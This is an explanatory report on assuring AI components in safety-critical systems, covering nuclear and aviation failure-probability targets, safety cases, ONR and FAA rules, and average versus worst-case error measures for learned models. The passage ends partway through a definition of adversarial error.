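# Assurance of safety-critical AI: the reliability demanded where failure is unacceptable, and how it can be shown

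## What it means to assure a system that must not fail

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples include nuclear reactors, airliners, railway signals and hospital ventilators. Assurance means establishing justified confidence that such a system meets its safety requirements, using evidence that others can examine. Regulators commonly want that confidence before the system enters service. Engineers developed assurance methods first for machinery, then for electronics, and then for software that programmers write line by line. They now also want to use learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data, alongside ordinary code, but the older methods are poorly suited to these components.

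At Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the English coast, a computer-based protection system monitors the reactor and must shut it down ("trip" it) when conditions become dangerous. It may wait years for a demand (an occasion when the plant needs protecting), and then it must act correctly at the first attempt, in a plant state that nobody could have predicted exactly. Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998), in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, the report of a British study group, put the software at about 100,000 lines of code plus roughly as much configuration data. A second, hard-wired protection system backs up the computer. Even so, the nuclear inspectorate would not allow the computer's software into operation without an acceptable safety case, according to the UK Parliament's *Sizewell B*, a ministerial answer from October 1991. A safety case is a structured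 argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

### Zero tolerance, and why the permitted number is not zero

Zero chance of failure cannot be an engineering requirement, because every device has some chance of failing and no finite body of evidence could show that the chance is zero. People sometimes say that society has zero tolerance for nuclear accidents, which is a fair description of an attitude to the consequences but not a standard that engineers can meet. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, states that "there is no perfect safety" and counts a system as safe when its risk falls below a tolerable level, meaning one that society accepts in a given context.

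Nuclear regulation comes closest to requiring zero risk in the idea of "practical elimination". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies it to sequences of events that could lead to an early or a large release of radioactivity. Designers must show that such a sequence is physically impossible or, failing that, show with high confidence that it is extremely unlikely, which is a claim about probability.

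Demanding that a system must not fail means setting a very small permitted probability of failure, along with rules about design and evidence. For Sizewell B, the permitted probability was one failure in 1,000 demands (10⁻³) for the computer and one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) for the hard-wired system. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), sets out such rules. Designers should avoid complexity. Where the most important safety functions need several protection systems of different design, and one of them is a computer, at least one other should not be. The developer must show good practice at every stage of production, and a team independent of the supplier must then examine the finished product. ONR wants these rules because it does not think a failure probability for software is enough on its own. It wants the safety case to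 rest mainly on analysis of the design and code, with statistical testing in support.

British law retains some of the zero-tolerance attitude by requiring operators to keep reducing risk even after the plant has met its target. They must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means looking for improvements until the cost is out of proportion to the safety gained.

### Hazards, failures and how to count them

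*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines a hazard as a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. Risk combines how often the harm occurs with how bad it is, so a rare meltdown and a common car crash can both carry a high risk. Engineers first try to remove a hazard, then limit its effects if they cannot. If the hazard is fire, they remove fuel and sources of ignition, and add a fire suppression system if that is not enough. The new system can also fail, so they repeat the analysis with it included.

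A failure is an occasion when a system does not meet its safety requirements. A fault is a flaw that can cause a failure, though it may stay in a system for decades without doing so. Bäckström, Holmberg and colleagues, in *Quantification of reactor protection system software reliability*, distinguish between protection software failing to act when the plant needs it and acting when there is no need. The 10⁻³ figure for Sizewell B covers only failures to trip the reactor and keep it safe afterwards. Needless trips matter less, but they need a separate limit.

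Engineers express the requirement differently depending on how the system works. For a system that responds only to rare demands, they use the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails when needed. For one that works all the time, such as an aircraft's flight controls, they use a failure rate, which is the expected number of dangerous failures per hour of operation. When a system responds to demands, the frequency of accidents depends on both its probability of failure and how often demands arise. If a plant produces a demand every two years on average and its protection fails once in 1,000 demands, the plant will go unprotected about once in 2,000 years. Halving either the frequency of demands or the probability of failure would make this half as frequent.

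### How reliable it is, how reliable it must be, and how sure anyone is

These are three separate questions, and arguments about safety often run them together.

A system's actual reliability depends on the system and its surroundings, and nobody knows it exactly. People decide how reliable the system must be. The National Academies describe this decision as the outcome of a dialogue among engineers, companies, regulators and the public, and note that the same aircraft may face one standard in commercial use and another in military use. Confidence, the usual word for how sure someone is of a system's reliability, depends on the evidence.

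A typical claim carries two probabilities: "the probability of failure on demand is below 10⁻³, with 99% confidence". The 10⁻³ is about the system. The 99% is about the state of knowledge of the people making the claim, and more testing can raise it while the system stays exactly as it was. When ONR calls a figure conservative, it means one with 95 to 99% confidence behind it. Bloomfield and Rushby treat confidence as a subjective probability, so that someone who is 95% confident in the usual methods of assurance allows a 5% chance that faults remain. (Not every statistician would read the confidence level of a test that way.)

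A system can be reliable enough even when there is too little evidence to be confident that it is. Littlewood and colleagues observed that some aircraft software had run for many years in hundreds of aircraft without failing, so very high reliability is evidently achievable. But that evidence came only after years of use, and regulators have to decide at the start. It also does not transfer easily to the next program, which will have unique features and probably a changed development process.

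ONR's guidance limits the reliability an operator can claim for a computer-based system to what the operator can justify, even though the software may be far more reliable. Without a sufficiently robust justification, the operator should get credit for no better than about three failures in ten demands. With the best justification that present techniques allow, ONR thinks the limit for any single computer-based safety system is one failure in 10,000 demands.

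### Random and systematic failure

Hardware fails through physical changes such as metal fatigue, insulation breakdown and corroded contacts. A relay can work today and fail tomorrow under the same measured conditions. Engineers call this random hardware failure. They can estimate its rate from records of many similar parts and guard against it by fitting spares.

A systematic failure comes from a design flaw and recurs whenever the same conditions recur. Spares of the same design do not help because each contains the same flaw. Software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic. If a program fails on a particular input, it will fail again whenever it receives that input with the same timing and internal state, until someone corrects the fault.

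Probabilities can describe software failures even though a program either contains faults or does not. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, explains that the word "systematic" describes how a fault turns into a failure, not when failures will happen. Their timing is uncertain because nobody knows when the next input that triggers a fault will arrive, or which of the untried inputs would trigger one. If the developers knew which inputs those were, they would fix the program. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* describes how the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 applies this idea by treating successive runs of a program as repeated random trials, each with the same chance of success. Analysts have used this approach on the software of British nuclear protection systems.

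The same reasoning covers a neural network whose training has ended. Such a network is a long piece of arithmetic with fixed numbers, called weights, and the same input always gives the same output. Write x for an input, q(x) for the probability that the next demand brings x, and f(x) for the network's result on x, with 1 for failure and 0 for success. Then

probability of failure on demand = Σ q(x) · f(x),

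where the sum runs over all possible inputs. There is no chance in f. All the chance is in q, the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs the system meets in use.

Suppose a network that reads a camera image fails whenever the sun is low and straight ahead, and only then. At a site where that happens in one demand out of 1,000, its probability of failure on demand is 10⁻³. At a site where it happens in one out of 50, the same network's probability of failure is twenty times higher. Littlewood notes that, for software in general, people who speak loosely of a product's reliability mean its reliability in a particular environment.

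(The formula assumes that the network stays fixed and that the input settles the output. A generative model that draws its answer at random can succeed and fail on the same input, so f(x) becomes a number between 0 and 1. If a system goes on learning in service, f itself changes, and evidence about last month's version may not apply to this month's.)

The operational domain is the stated range of conditions in which the system is meant to work, and the operational profile describes how often each input within that range occurs. The claim covers only inputs within the domain. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose builders reused software from Ariane 4. The software failed during launch, under conditions for which nobody had designed it. The researchers also note that many so-called software failures happen this way, when a combination of conditions that engineers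 had judged impossible occurs.

There are too many possible inputs to avoid these difficulties by testing them all. Littlewood and colleagues describe a hypothetical system with 50 sensors, each reading on a 100-point scale. It has 100⁵⁰ possible inputs, and testing them all at one per second would take about 10⁹² years. A small grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, has more than 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible values. Most of these are noise that no camera would produce, but nobody has a list of the ones that matter.

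### What training changes

The difficulties described so far apply to neural networks and other complicated programs alike. In 1998 Littlewood and colleagues warned that the discontinuous logic of software limits what successful tests can show about its future behaviour and makes the effects of changes hard to foresee. These are also standard complaints about neural networks, but conventional software comes with a design that people can read and reason about.

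According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the central principle of traditional assurance is near-complete understanding of the system. The developers must show that the requirements, if met, would keep the system safe in its environment, that the specification satisfies the requirements, and that the program satisfies the specification. They must also show that anything in the program that did not come from the requirements, such as the unused parts of a software library, does no unacceptable harm. Each step needs explicit reasons that someone else can check.

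Training makes a component harder to assure, partly because its specification is usually incomplete. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the British safety consultancy Adelard wrote for ONR, explains that a developer can ask for a component that identifies humans in an image, but cannot write down which arrangements of pixels show a human. Adelard argues that if somebody could state the right answer for every input, it would probably be possible to program the function without AI. In practice the training data become the specification, including their gaps and errors, and they may not match what the designer had in mind. Without a complete specification, developers cannot list every possible failure either. The argument is weaker when a network replaces a slow calculation or a very large table, because engineers already have the correct values to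 compare its output with.

Neural networks also weaken the link between requirement and implementation. In a well-documented conventional project, a reviewer can trace a line of code back through the design to a requirement. A neural network may contain millions or billions of weights, which an automatic procedure adjusted to improve results on the training examples, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. This also undermines the check that any extras are harmless, since a reviewer cannot separate the part of the network that does the job from whatever else it learned in training. Analysts can still check some things, for instance by proving that the code that runs the network will not crash. But Adelard says that independent checking of the trained behaviour often means testing a "black box".

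Learned components are also much harder to repair than conventional code. A fault in conventional code has a location, and good structure limits how far the effects of a correction can spread. Even so, for critical systems, Littlewood recommends treating a corrected program as a new one and counting only the failure-free running since the last change, because any correction may introduce a new fault. Developers of a learned component can add data or alter the model and train again, but this changes behaviour across all inputs, including those the old version handled correctly, and for all but the simplest models nobody can predict how. Adelard expects such changes to introduce new errors, and every test has to start again.

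This is why Adelard, while agreeing that the failures of a fixed network are systematic in principle, finds it more practical to treat them as random. However, established methods for random hardware failure trace a system's failure to the failure of particular parts, and a network has no such parts. In 1998, Littlewood and colleagues advised against using neural networks in high-integrity systems because nobody could readily validate their behaviour. In 2026, Adelard judges that a learned component cannot yet match the reliability of conventional software, though it accepts that in some uses the safety benefit may outweigh the added risk.

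## The failure rates that safety standards demand

Safety standards usually grade failures by the harm they could do, and allow the more harmful ones less often. Civil aviation has the clearest scale. *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is a guide for manufacturers of large aeroplanes from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Manufacturers must identify each "failure condition", a state of the aircraft that failures or mistakes could cause, and grade it by its effects. A minor condition adds slightly to the crew's workload. A major one cuts safety margins significantly and may injure passengers. A hazardous one could kill a small number of people, or overload the pilots so badly that they can't be relied on. A catastrophic one would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

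Each grade has a limit, which the FAA expresses as an average probability per flight hour. Engineers calculate this probability by predicting how many times a condition will occur over the working lives of all aircraft of the type, then dividing by the total hours those aircraft will fly. The limit for a catastrophic condition is about 10⁻⁹, or once in a billion hours. The FAA calls such a condition "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to occur even once in the life of the whole fleet. For example, if 1,000 aircraft fly 50,000 hours each, a condition at the limit has about one chance in 20 of ever occurring.

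Many other industries use IEC 61508, which the National Academies call a "horizontal" standard because it covers a technology wherever people use it. Some industries, including railways and road vehicles, also have their own "vertical" standards. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. For a system that responds to demands, each level covers a tenfold band of failure probability, as Littlewood and colleagues noted from the draft standard. For a system that works continuously, the bands are failure rates, which ONR gives per year. The numbers are the same in both cases, as they would be for a system that faces one demand a year. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year puts the SIL 4 band at roughly 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour.

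| Where the limit applies | Grade | Permitted failure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large civil aircraft | Minor | about 10⁻³ per flight hour | FAA |
| Large civil aircraft | Major | about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour | FAA |
| Large civil aircraft | Hazardous | about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour | FAA |
| Large civil aircraft | Catastrophic | about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | FAA |
| IEC 61508 safety functions | SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ per demand, or per year | ONR |
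| IEC 61508 safety functions | SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² per demand, or per year | ONR |
| IEC 61508 safety functions | SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ per demand, or per year | Littlewood and colleagues, ONR |
| IEC 61508 safety functions | SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ per demand, or per year | Littlewood and colleagues, ONR |
| Computers in British nuclear plants | Class 3 | best claim 10⁻² per demand, or per year | ONR |
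| Computers in British nuclear plants | Class 2 | best claim 10⁻³ per demand, or per year | ONR |
| Computers in British nuclear plants | Class 1 | best claim 10⁻⁴ per demand, or per year | ONR |
| Sizewell B's computer-based protection | Requirement for this system | 10⁻³ per demand | Littlewood |

The rows cannot be ranked by their exponents alone. Comparing 10⁻⁹ per hour with 10⁻⁴ per demand requires knowing how often demands arise. The aviation figures also apply to events that affect the whole aircraft, whereas the nuclear figures apply to one of several systems that protect a plant.

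### From tolerable harm to a permitted probability

A target failure rate starts from a judgement about how much harm people will accept, which depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) observes that people seem to tolerate deaths in cars more readily than in aircraft or trains.

Engineers then divide the tolerable frequency among the things that could cause the harm. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the aviation figure as a share of the objective for all of an aircraft's systems together, which is less than one accident in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. If a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, an equal share for each is 10⁻⁹ per hour.

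The result depends on the assumption that there are 100 conditions. In the fleet described above, which flies 50 million hours, 100 conditions all at their limits would produce about five catastrophic accidents. A more complex aircraft with 300 such conditions could meet the limit for each and still have three times the total risk. The FAA first attached numbers to system failures in 1982 to stop the growing number of safety-critical systems from making catastrophic accidents more likely. A limit on each condition prevents that increase only while the number of conditions stays near 100.

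For a protection system, the frequency of demands also enters the calculation:

permitted probability of failure on demand = tolerable accident frequency ÷ frequency of demands.

Suppose a regulator will tolerate one large release from a plant in a million years, and ten different faults could each lead to one. If the limit is divided equally among the faults, each may cause a release no more than once in 10 million years, or 10⁻⁷ per year. If one of the faults is a failure of the cooling pumps, which happens once in 100 years (10⁻² per year), the protection system may fail in at most 10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ of the cases where the pumps fail.

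That is ten times stricter than the best claim ONR allows for a single computer. The designers could fit better pumps, making the fault ten times rarer, so that 10⁻⁴ is enough. They could give this fault a larger share of the allowance and cut the shares of others. Or they could add a second protection system, so that a release requires both to fail. If the second system fails once in 100 demands, independently of the computer, the computer needs to achieve only 10⁻³.

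Sizewell B's designers divided the work in a similar way. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1989), the record of the UK Parliament, the computer would protect against all faults and the hard-wired system would cover the "less unlikely" ones. The permitted failure probabilities were 10⁻³ for the computer and 10⁻⁴ for the hard-wired system. For example, a fault that occurs once a year would defeat both systems about once in 10 million years, if they fail independently. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 years would defeat the computer alone equally rarely, so the hard-wired system matters most for common faults.

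### Why aviation gives software a level of rigour

Engineers can calculate the probability of a failure condition from the known failure rates of pumps, sensors and wiring, but they have no comparable figure for mistakes in a new program. The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence that stops a part from working as intended. It classes mistakes in the requirements, design or implementation as errors, which may cause failures but are not counted as failures themselves.

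Developers used to find errors by testing a system exhaustively or inspecting it directly, and the FAA still accepts this for simple systems. For complex systems, where exhaustive testing is impossible or impractical, the FAA accepts "development assurance", which means a planned programme to find and correct errors. Developers identify the requirements, including those that arise from interactions between systems, and check that they are complete and correct. They then verify that the design meets the requirements and that a fault in one part cannot spread.

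The more severe the possible failure, the more rigorously software must be developed and verified. In DO-178, the software standard that the FAA recognises, the strictest grade is Level A, for software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe. The grades go down to Level E, for software that has no effect on safety. Level A software is not assigned a failure probability. Any figure would be only an opinion, because demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour by testing would take far more flying than any test programme could include.

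The FAA similarly exempts escape equipment and emergency lighting from the probability rules, because evacuations vary too much for the agency to define scenarios in which to calculate the probability of failure. It requires particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations instead.

Level A shows that people looked hard for mistakes, but nobody has an accepted way to convert it into a failure rate. The evidence for this approach is the accident record. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has had an accident because developers failed in verification, the step of showing that a system satisfies its safety requirements. They trace every failure of a modern aircraft to requirements that did not deal with all the hazards. Their example is the Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, a flight-control function whose designers did not properly deal with a fault in a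 single sensor. The record suggests that aviation's methods work well for software that people write from explicit requirements. It offers much less support for using them on a learned component, which takes most of its specification from data.

### Why British nuclear practice limits the claim

ONR shares the FAA's doubts about calculating software reliability, but a nuclear operator still needs a failure probability for each protection system to work out how often an accident could happen. ONR therefore allows operators to claim one, but no lower than 10⁻⁴ per demand for any single computer.

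To claim 10⁻⁴, the operator must use a system that meets SIL 4, the highest level. The SIL 4 band runs from 10⁻⁴ down to 10⁻⁵, so the operator gets credit only for the weakest figure in the band. For a Class 2 system, ONR's starting point is 10⁻², and the operator needs a particularly strong case to claim 10⁻³.

ONR also tries to stop operators from getting around the limit by combining many small claims. It tells inspectors that ordinary control systems, not built to a high standard, should normally get credit for together reducing the chance of an accident by a factor of no more than about ten. This applies even if there are three such systems and each reduces the chance by a factor of ten. Multiplying the three to get a factor of 1,000 would ignore the possibility that their software might share an undiscovered fault.

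The reasoning goes back to the British study group that examined Sizewell B and other systems. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that the reliability anyone can demonstrate for software is "quite modest", and that safety cases should not depend on more. Under a limit, an operator with unusually good software gets no extra credit for it and may have to pay for another protection system, but the plant's safety does not depend on a claim that nobody could check. ONR may accept a better figure if software engineering improves, or in the plant-wide risk model, which uses best estimates instead of conservative ones.

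The study group found that a safety case acceptable in one industry might not be acceptable in another, even within Britain, and said that the reasons should be investigated. One likely reason for the difference between reactors and aircraft is that a fairly simple hard-wired system can shut a reactor down to a safe state if the computer fails. An aircraft in flight has to keep flying, and a simple device may not be able to take over from its flight-control computers.

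### Requirements that are not probabilities

Aviation adopted numerical limits on the probability of failure late. In its early years, according to the FAA, engineers judged systems against requirements such as the "single fault" criterion, a version of which still applies alongside the probability limits. Designers must assume that any one part may fail during any flight, however unlikely that is, and the result must not be catastrophic. If losing one valve would bring down the aircraft, the design breaks the rule even if the valve's failure rate, estimated from its records, is 10⁻¹². The FAA makes narrow exceptions, for instance when the failure is so physically implausible that nobody expects it to happen.

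The valve's calculated failure rate is comfortably within the numerical limit, but an error in the data or assumptions behind it could make the true rate thousands of times higher. Because of this uncertainty, the FAA considers calculation alone generally insufficient to show that a condition is extremely improbable. A second, independent part gives some protection if the calculation for the first is wrong.

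The FAA counts a set of failures as a single failure unless designers can show that they are independent. If two computers run the same program and a fault in it could stop both, losing both counts as a single failure, so the pair does not satisfy the rule on single failures.

A backup is also useless if it has already failed unnoticed. The FAA wants designers to eliminate hidden failures where practical, and to limit how long the remaining ones can stay hidden. One method it accepts is to multiply the part's failure rate by the longest time a failure could stay hidden, and keep the result at or below 1 in 1,000. A part that fails once in 100,000 hours would need checking at least every 100 hours.

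The nuclear single-failure rule similarly requires that one failure not prevent a safety system from doing its job. Betts and Welbourne (1992) describe how each of Sizewell B's two protection systems has four channels and acts when two of them vote to. If one channel is dead, the other three can still shut down the reactor, and a false vote from a single channel doesn't cause a shutdown. Operators can also take one channel out of service for repair and still tolerate the loss of another.

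Extra channels do little against common-cause failures, in which supposedly separate parts fail for the same reason. Daly and Orme (1992) reported in *The reliability of the Sizewell `B´ reactor protection system* that the possibility of such failures, rather than random breakdowns, limited the reliability anyone could claim for either protection system.

Regulators therefore also ask for diversity, meaning systems that do the same job by different means. *Safety Systems and Defence in Depth in Nuclear New Build*, from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, describes a newer reactor with two digital systems and a third that uses no computer. When ONR assessed the UK HPR1000, a Chinese reactor design, it found significant shortfalls in how the developers had produced the main computer platform, but it accepted that the hardware-based secondary protection system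 was different enough from it.

Littlewood and colleagues thought that writing two different programs for the same task might well help, but they did not believe claims of extremely high reliability that assumed the programs would fail completely independently. If each program fails once in 1,000 demands, the chance that both fail on the same demand may be much higher than one in a million, because different programmers can find the same situations difficult.

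British operators must also reduce risks to a level that is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. An operator could therefore probably decline to install a very expensive device that would prevent only one accident in a billion years.

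ALARP is hard to apply to software, as Littlewood and colleagues noted. An engineer can estimate how much a second valve would reduce the risk and compare that with its price, but nobody can say how much another six months of code analysis would reduce a program's probability of failure. ONR instead asks operators to explain why further measures would not be reasonably practicable. It encourages them to agree the methods for a new system with inspectors early in the project. If a much better method appears later, operators should consider whether adopting it would be reasonably practicable.

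### Should the target be a number or a competent human?

The targets described so far don't depend on who or what did the job before. When a machine takes over a task from people, the alternative is to require it to be at least as safe as a competent human, as Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does for self-driving vehicles.

The case for a human benchmark is that a stricter standard can keep a safer machine off the road. Suppose that competent drivers cause one fatal crash in 2 million hours of driving, and a machine causes one in 4 million. Replacing the drivers would halve the number of fatal crashes. But the machine's rate, 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, is 250 times the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic condition, so a regulator who insisted on that limit would keep the more dangerous drivers on the road. A human benchmark is also easier to test against, because the failure rate to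 be shown is much higher.

However, the comparison needs a human failure rate, and there may not be one. The FAA does not consider it feasible at present to put probabilities on the errors of pilots and maintenance staff. Its method of analysis is to assume that the crew will respond correctly to a warning if they can recognise it and the response does not overload them. There would therefore be no human failure rate to compare with that of a machine that took over the response. The comparison makes even less sense for a reactor protection system, because the alternative to a computer is usually a set of hard-wired circuits.

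Even for driving, where records are plentiful, the human benchmark depends on which drivers it includes. An average over all drivers includes drunk and exhausted ones, so a machine could beat it and still be worse than a sober, attentive driver. Averages also hide failures that happen together. One driver's lapse affects one car, but a flaw in a network that controls 100,000 cars could simultaneously affect all those that meet the same conditions, such as fog.

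People may also expect more of machines than of each other. Bloomfield and Rushby write that deaths caused by autonomous vehicles have been judged 100 times less tolerable than deaths in accidents caused by human drivers. They do not say who made this judgement or how, so the factor is weak evidence. But if it is even roughly right, it nearly settles the dispute in the example above, because a machine 100 times safer than the competent drivers would cause one fatal crash in 200 million hours, or 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, only five times the aviation limit.

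The human benchmark is most useful as a minimum, for tasks that people already do and that have good records. A machine that does worse than a competent person is hard to justify unless it brings some other large benefit. Doing better is not enough by itself, at least in Britain, because ALARP would still require the developer to make any further improvement whose cost was not grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

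## Average performance and worst-case performance

Developers of learned components usually report accuracy, the share of test examples that the component gets right. An accuracy of 99.99% does not prove that a component meets a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, because accuracy depends on which examples the developers tested and counts every mistake equally, however much harm it would do.

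### Measures of error, from the average to the worst case

As before, q(x) is the probability that input x comes up in use, and f(x) is 1 if the component fails on x and 0 if it succeeds. Then

average error = Σ q(x) · f(x), summed over all inputs,

worst-case error = the maximum of f(x) over all x in a chosen set S.

If testers draw their examples at random from the operational profile, the share of wrong answers is an estimate of the average error. The worst-case error doesn't depend on q at all. It is 0 if the component handles every input in S, and 1 if it fails on even one. (Where mistakes come in degrees, analysts replace f(x) with a "loss", such as the number of metres by which a car misjudges a gap. The worst case is then the largest misjudgement.)

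Two other measures fall between the average and the worst case. To find the worst-group error, analysts divide the inputs into groups, such as kinds of weather, and report the highest error in any group. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) uses the equivalent for accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy in any group. The average error is the sum of the group errors, each weighted by the group's share of the inputs, so even total failure in a group that makes up 1 in 10,000 inputs barely changes it. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) splits an average score for image classifiers into class scores in the same way and takes the lowest as the worst case.

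The measure works only if someone has identified the right groups. For cases where nobody knows which groups matter, *Tutorial* (Saria and Subbaswamy, 2019) suggests clustering the data automatically to find regions with few examples.

Conditional value at risk, which is widely used in finance, does not require dividing cases into groups. It is the average loss over the worst fraction α of possible cases, such as the worst 1%. For a component that either passes or fails each case, with average error p, it equals p/α, or 1 if p is larger than α. When α is 100%, it is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks towards zero, it approaches the worst-case loss.

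Suppose a network is right on 99.99% of inputs and always wrong under one condition, which accounts for the remaining 1 in 10,000.

| Measure | Error of this network |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.01% |
| Worst group, if the condition is hidden in a group with 10% of the inputs | 0.1% |
| Worst 1% of cases | 1% |
| Worst group, if the condition is a group of its own | 100% |
| Worst 1 in 10,000 cases | 100% |
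| Worst case over all inputs | 100% |

### When the rare condition is the accident

Suppose this network reads a plant's sensors and reports either "normal" or "accident", and that it always gets accidents wrong. Its accuracy is still 99.99%, but its probability of failure on demand is 1. A device that always reported "normal" would score the same on both measures.

A different network could have the same accuracy and detect every accident, so all its mistakes would be false alarms. At one reading per second, it would raise nearly nine a day, and the operators would probably disconnect it, but its probability of failure on demand would be 0. So in this case an accuracy of 99.99% doesn't show whether the network can detect an accident.

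A high enough average accuracy would limit the probability of failure on demand. If demands make up a share d of all inputs, and the average error over all inputs is e, that probability can be no higher than e/d. With d at 1 in 10,000, guaranteeing a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻³ would require an average error below 10⁻⁷. Real accidents are much rarer than 1 in 10,000 inputs. If a plant spends one hour in ten years in an accident, the same guarantee would require an average error of about 10⁻⁸.

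One remedy is to test the network only on accidents, so that its performance is averaged over demands. Plants have few real accidents, so most of the examples would have to be simulated. The value of the simulated accidents would depend on how closely they resemble real ones.

### Safety targets are averages too

Safety targets do not rule out this kind of failure altogether. The 10⁻³ target for Sizewell B's computer is an average over demands, so a program that always failed on one kind of demand could meet it if that kind made up no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. The aviation limits are averages over a fleet's flying hours. According to the FAA, engineers usually calculate the probability of failure for a typical flight of average length and divide it by that length in hours.

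The objection to test accuracy is therefore that it averages over the examples somebody collected, while the target averages over the flights or demands that will actually occur. Nobody knows the distribution of those future cases exactly. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the Norwegian assurance company DNV, warns that failures tend to occur in the "tails", meaning unusual combinations of conditions, and that any estimate of their probability depends on the assumed operating distribution.

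Conditional value at risk can allow for this uncertainty. The average loss over the worst 1% of cases is also the highest average loss possible under any profile that makes no input more than 100 times as common as the engineers assumed. For the network in the table, this loss is 1%. An engineer who thinks the estimated frequencies might be wrong by a factor of up to 100 could use 1% in place of 0.01%.

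Aviation regulators recently changed one of the distributions they average over. Suppose a main system fails once in 10,000 hours, and its backup has a 1 in 100,000 chance of having already failed unnoticed. The chance of losing both is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹ per hour, which meets the limit for a catastrophic condition. But an aircraft that takes off with a failed backup faces a risk of 10⁻⁴ per hour, 100,000 times the average. The FAA rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024) covers pairs of failures like these, where one may stay hidden for more than one flight. It limits the "residual average probability", which is the chance of catastrophe averaged only over flights where the hidden failure is already present. That chance must be "remote", the grade for major conditions, or about 10⁻⁵ per hour. The design in the example would fail because its risk on those flights is 10⁻⁴ per hour.

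Nuclear regulation also contains a worst-case requirement. A plant's "design basis" is a defined set of severe conditions, such as a large pipe break, a loss of outside power or an earthquake of a stated strength. Designers must show that the plant would survive every one of them. They assume that each condition occurs, so a plant that would not survive one of them fails, however unlikely that condition is.

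A worst-case requirement covers only a chosen set of events, and regulators and designers leave out those they consider too rare. The requirement gives no protection against events outside the set. For example, the tsunami that flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011 was far higher than the one the plant's designers had allowed for.

A design basis is also harder to apply to a learned component than to a pump. "A large pipe break" is one entry on the list, but it can produce an enormous number of different sensor readings, depending on the size and location of the break and what the plant was doing at the time. The network must respond correctly to all of them to meet the requirement. Testing can check only a sample, so showing that the network is right on every reading would take a mathematical proof.

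### Why training widens the gap

Training makes a neural network more likely than a conventional program to fail on rare inputs. It usually adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss on the training examples. A condition that occurs once in 10,000 examples appears about 100 times in a million, so it has little weight in that average. The National Academies note that statistical learning tends to accept more mistakes on rare cases in exchange for fewer on common ones. Statistical learning can also rely on coincidences that hold for most of the data. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that used snow in the background as evidence for bears.

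Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, analyse a simple mathematical version of this problem. Each example has a core feature, which always indicates the right answer, and a misleading feature (the snow), which usually does. A feature's "separability", m, measures how easily a classifier can read it, and τ is the extra weight that the classifier gives to the misleading feature. The classifier simply adds up weighted evidence. Its accuracy on one group is

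Φ( (m₁ ± τ·m₂) / √(m₁ + τ²·m₂) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, m₁ belongs to the core feature and m₂ to the misleading one. The sign is plus where the two features agree and minus where they conflict.

If m₁ = 1 and m₂ = 4, the snow is easier to see than the animal. If the two also agree in 95% of examples, average accuracy is highest when τ is about 0.45. The classifier is then right 94.6% of the time overall. It is right in 98% of the cases where the features agree but in only 28% of those where they conflict, which is worse than chance. No other classifier of this kind has a better average, so these errors don't mean that training went wrong. But if the two groups became equally common, the classifier's accuracy would drop to about 63%.

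Distribution shift is a change in the distribution of inputs between training and use. The National Academies give three causes. The training data may not cover the whole operational domain, the data may come from a simulator that differs from reality, or cases that were rare in training may become common. The third is the easiest to handle because f stays the same. Engineers who know the error in each group can recalculate the average with new weights. If the new inputs never occurred in the test data, engineers cannot predict the error on them by reweighting old results. Saria and Subbaswamy cite a network that diagnosed pneumonia well from one hospital's X-rays but did significantly worse at two other hospital networks.

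*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six large vision models from OpenAI and Meta, which turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. The models were generally not robust to nine kinds of small, ordinary image change, including file compression and adjustments to brightness and contrast, and programs that relied on their output became less accurate. However, *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) found that performance fell gradually, rather than collapsing, as images became less like those used in training, sometimes at a rate comparable to that of humans.

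Adversarial inputs are inputs that somebody has altered on purpose to make a network fail. In the standard version, the attacker may add a small change δ to an image, no larger than a limit ε, while the right answer stays the same. The measure is

adversarial error = Σ q(x) · (the maximum of f(x + δ) over every δ within the limit).

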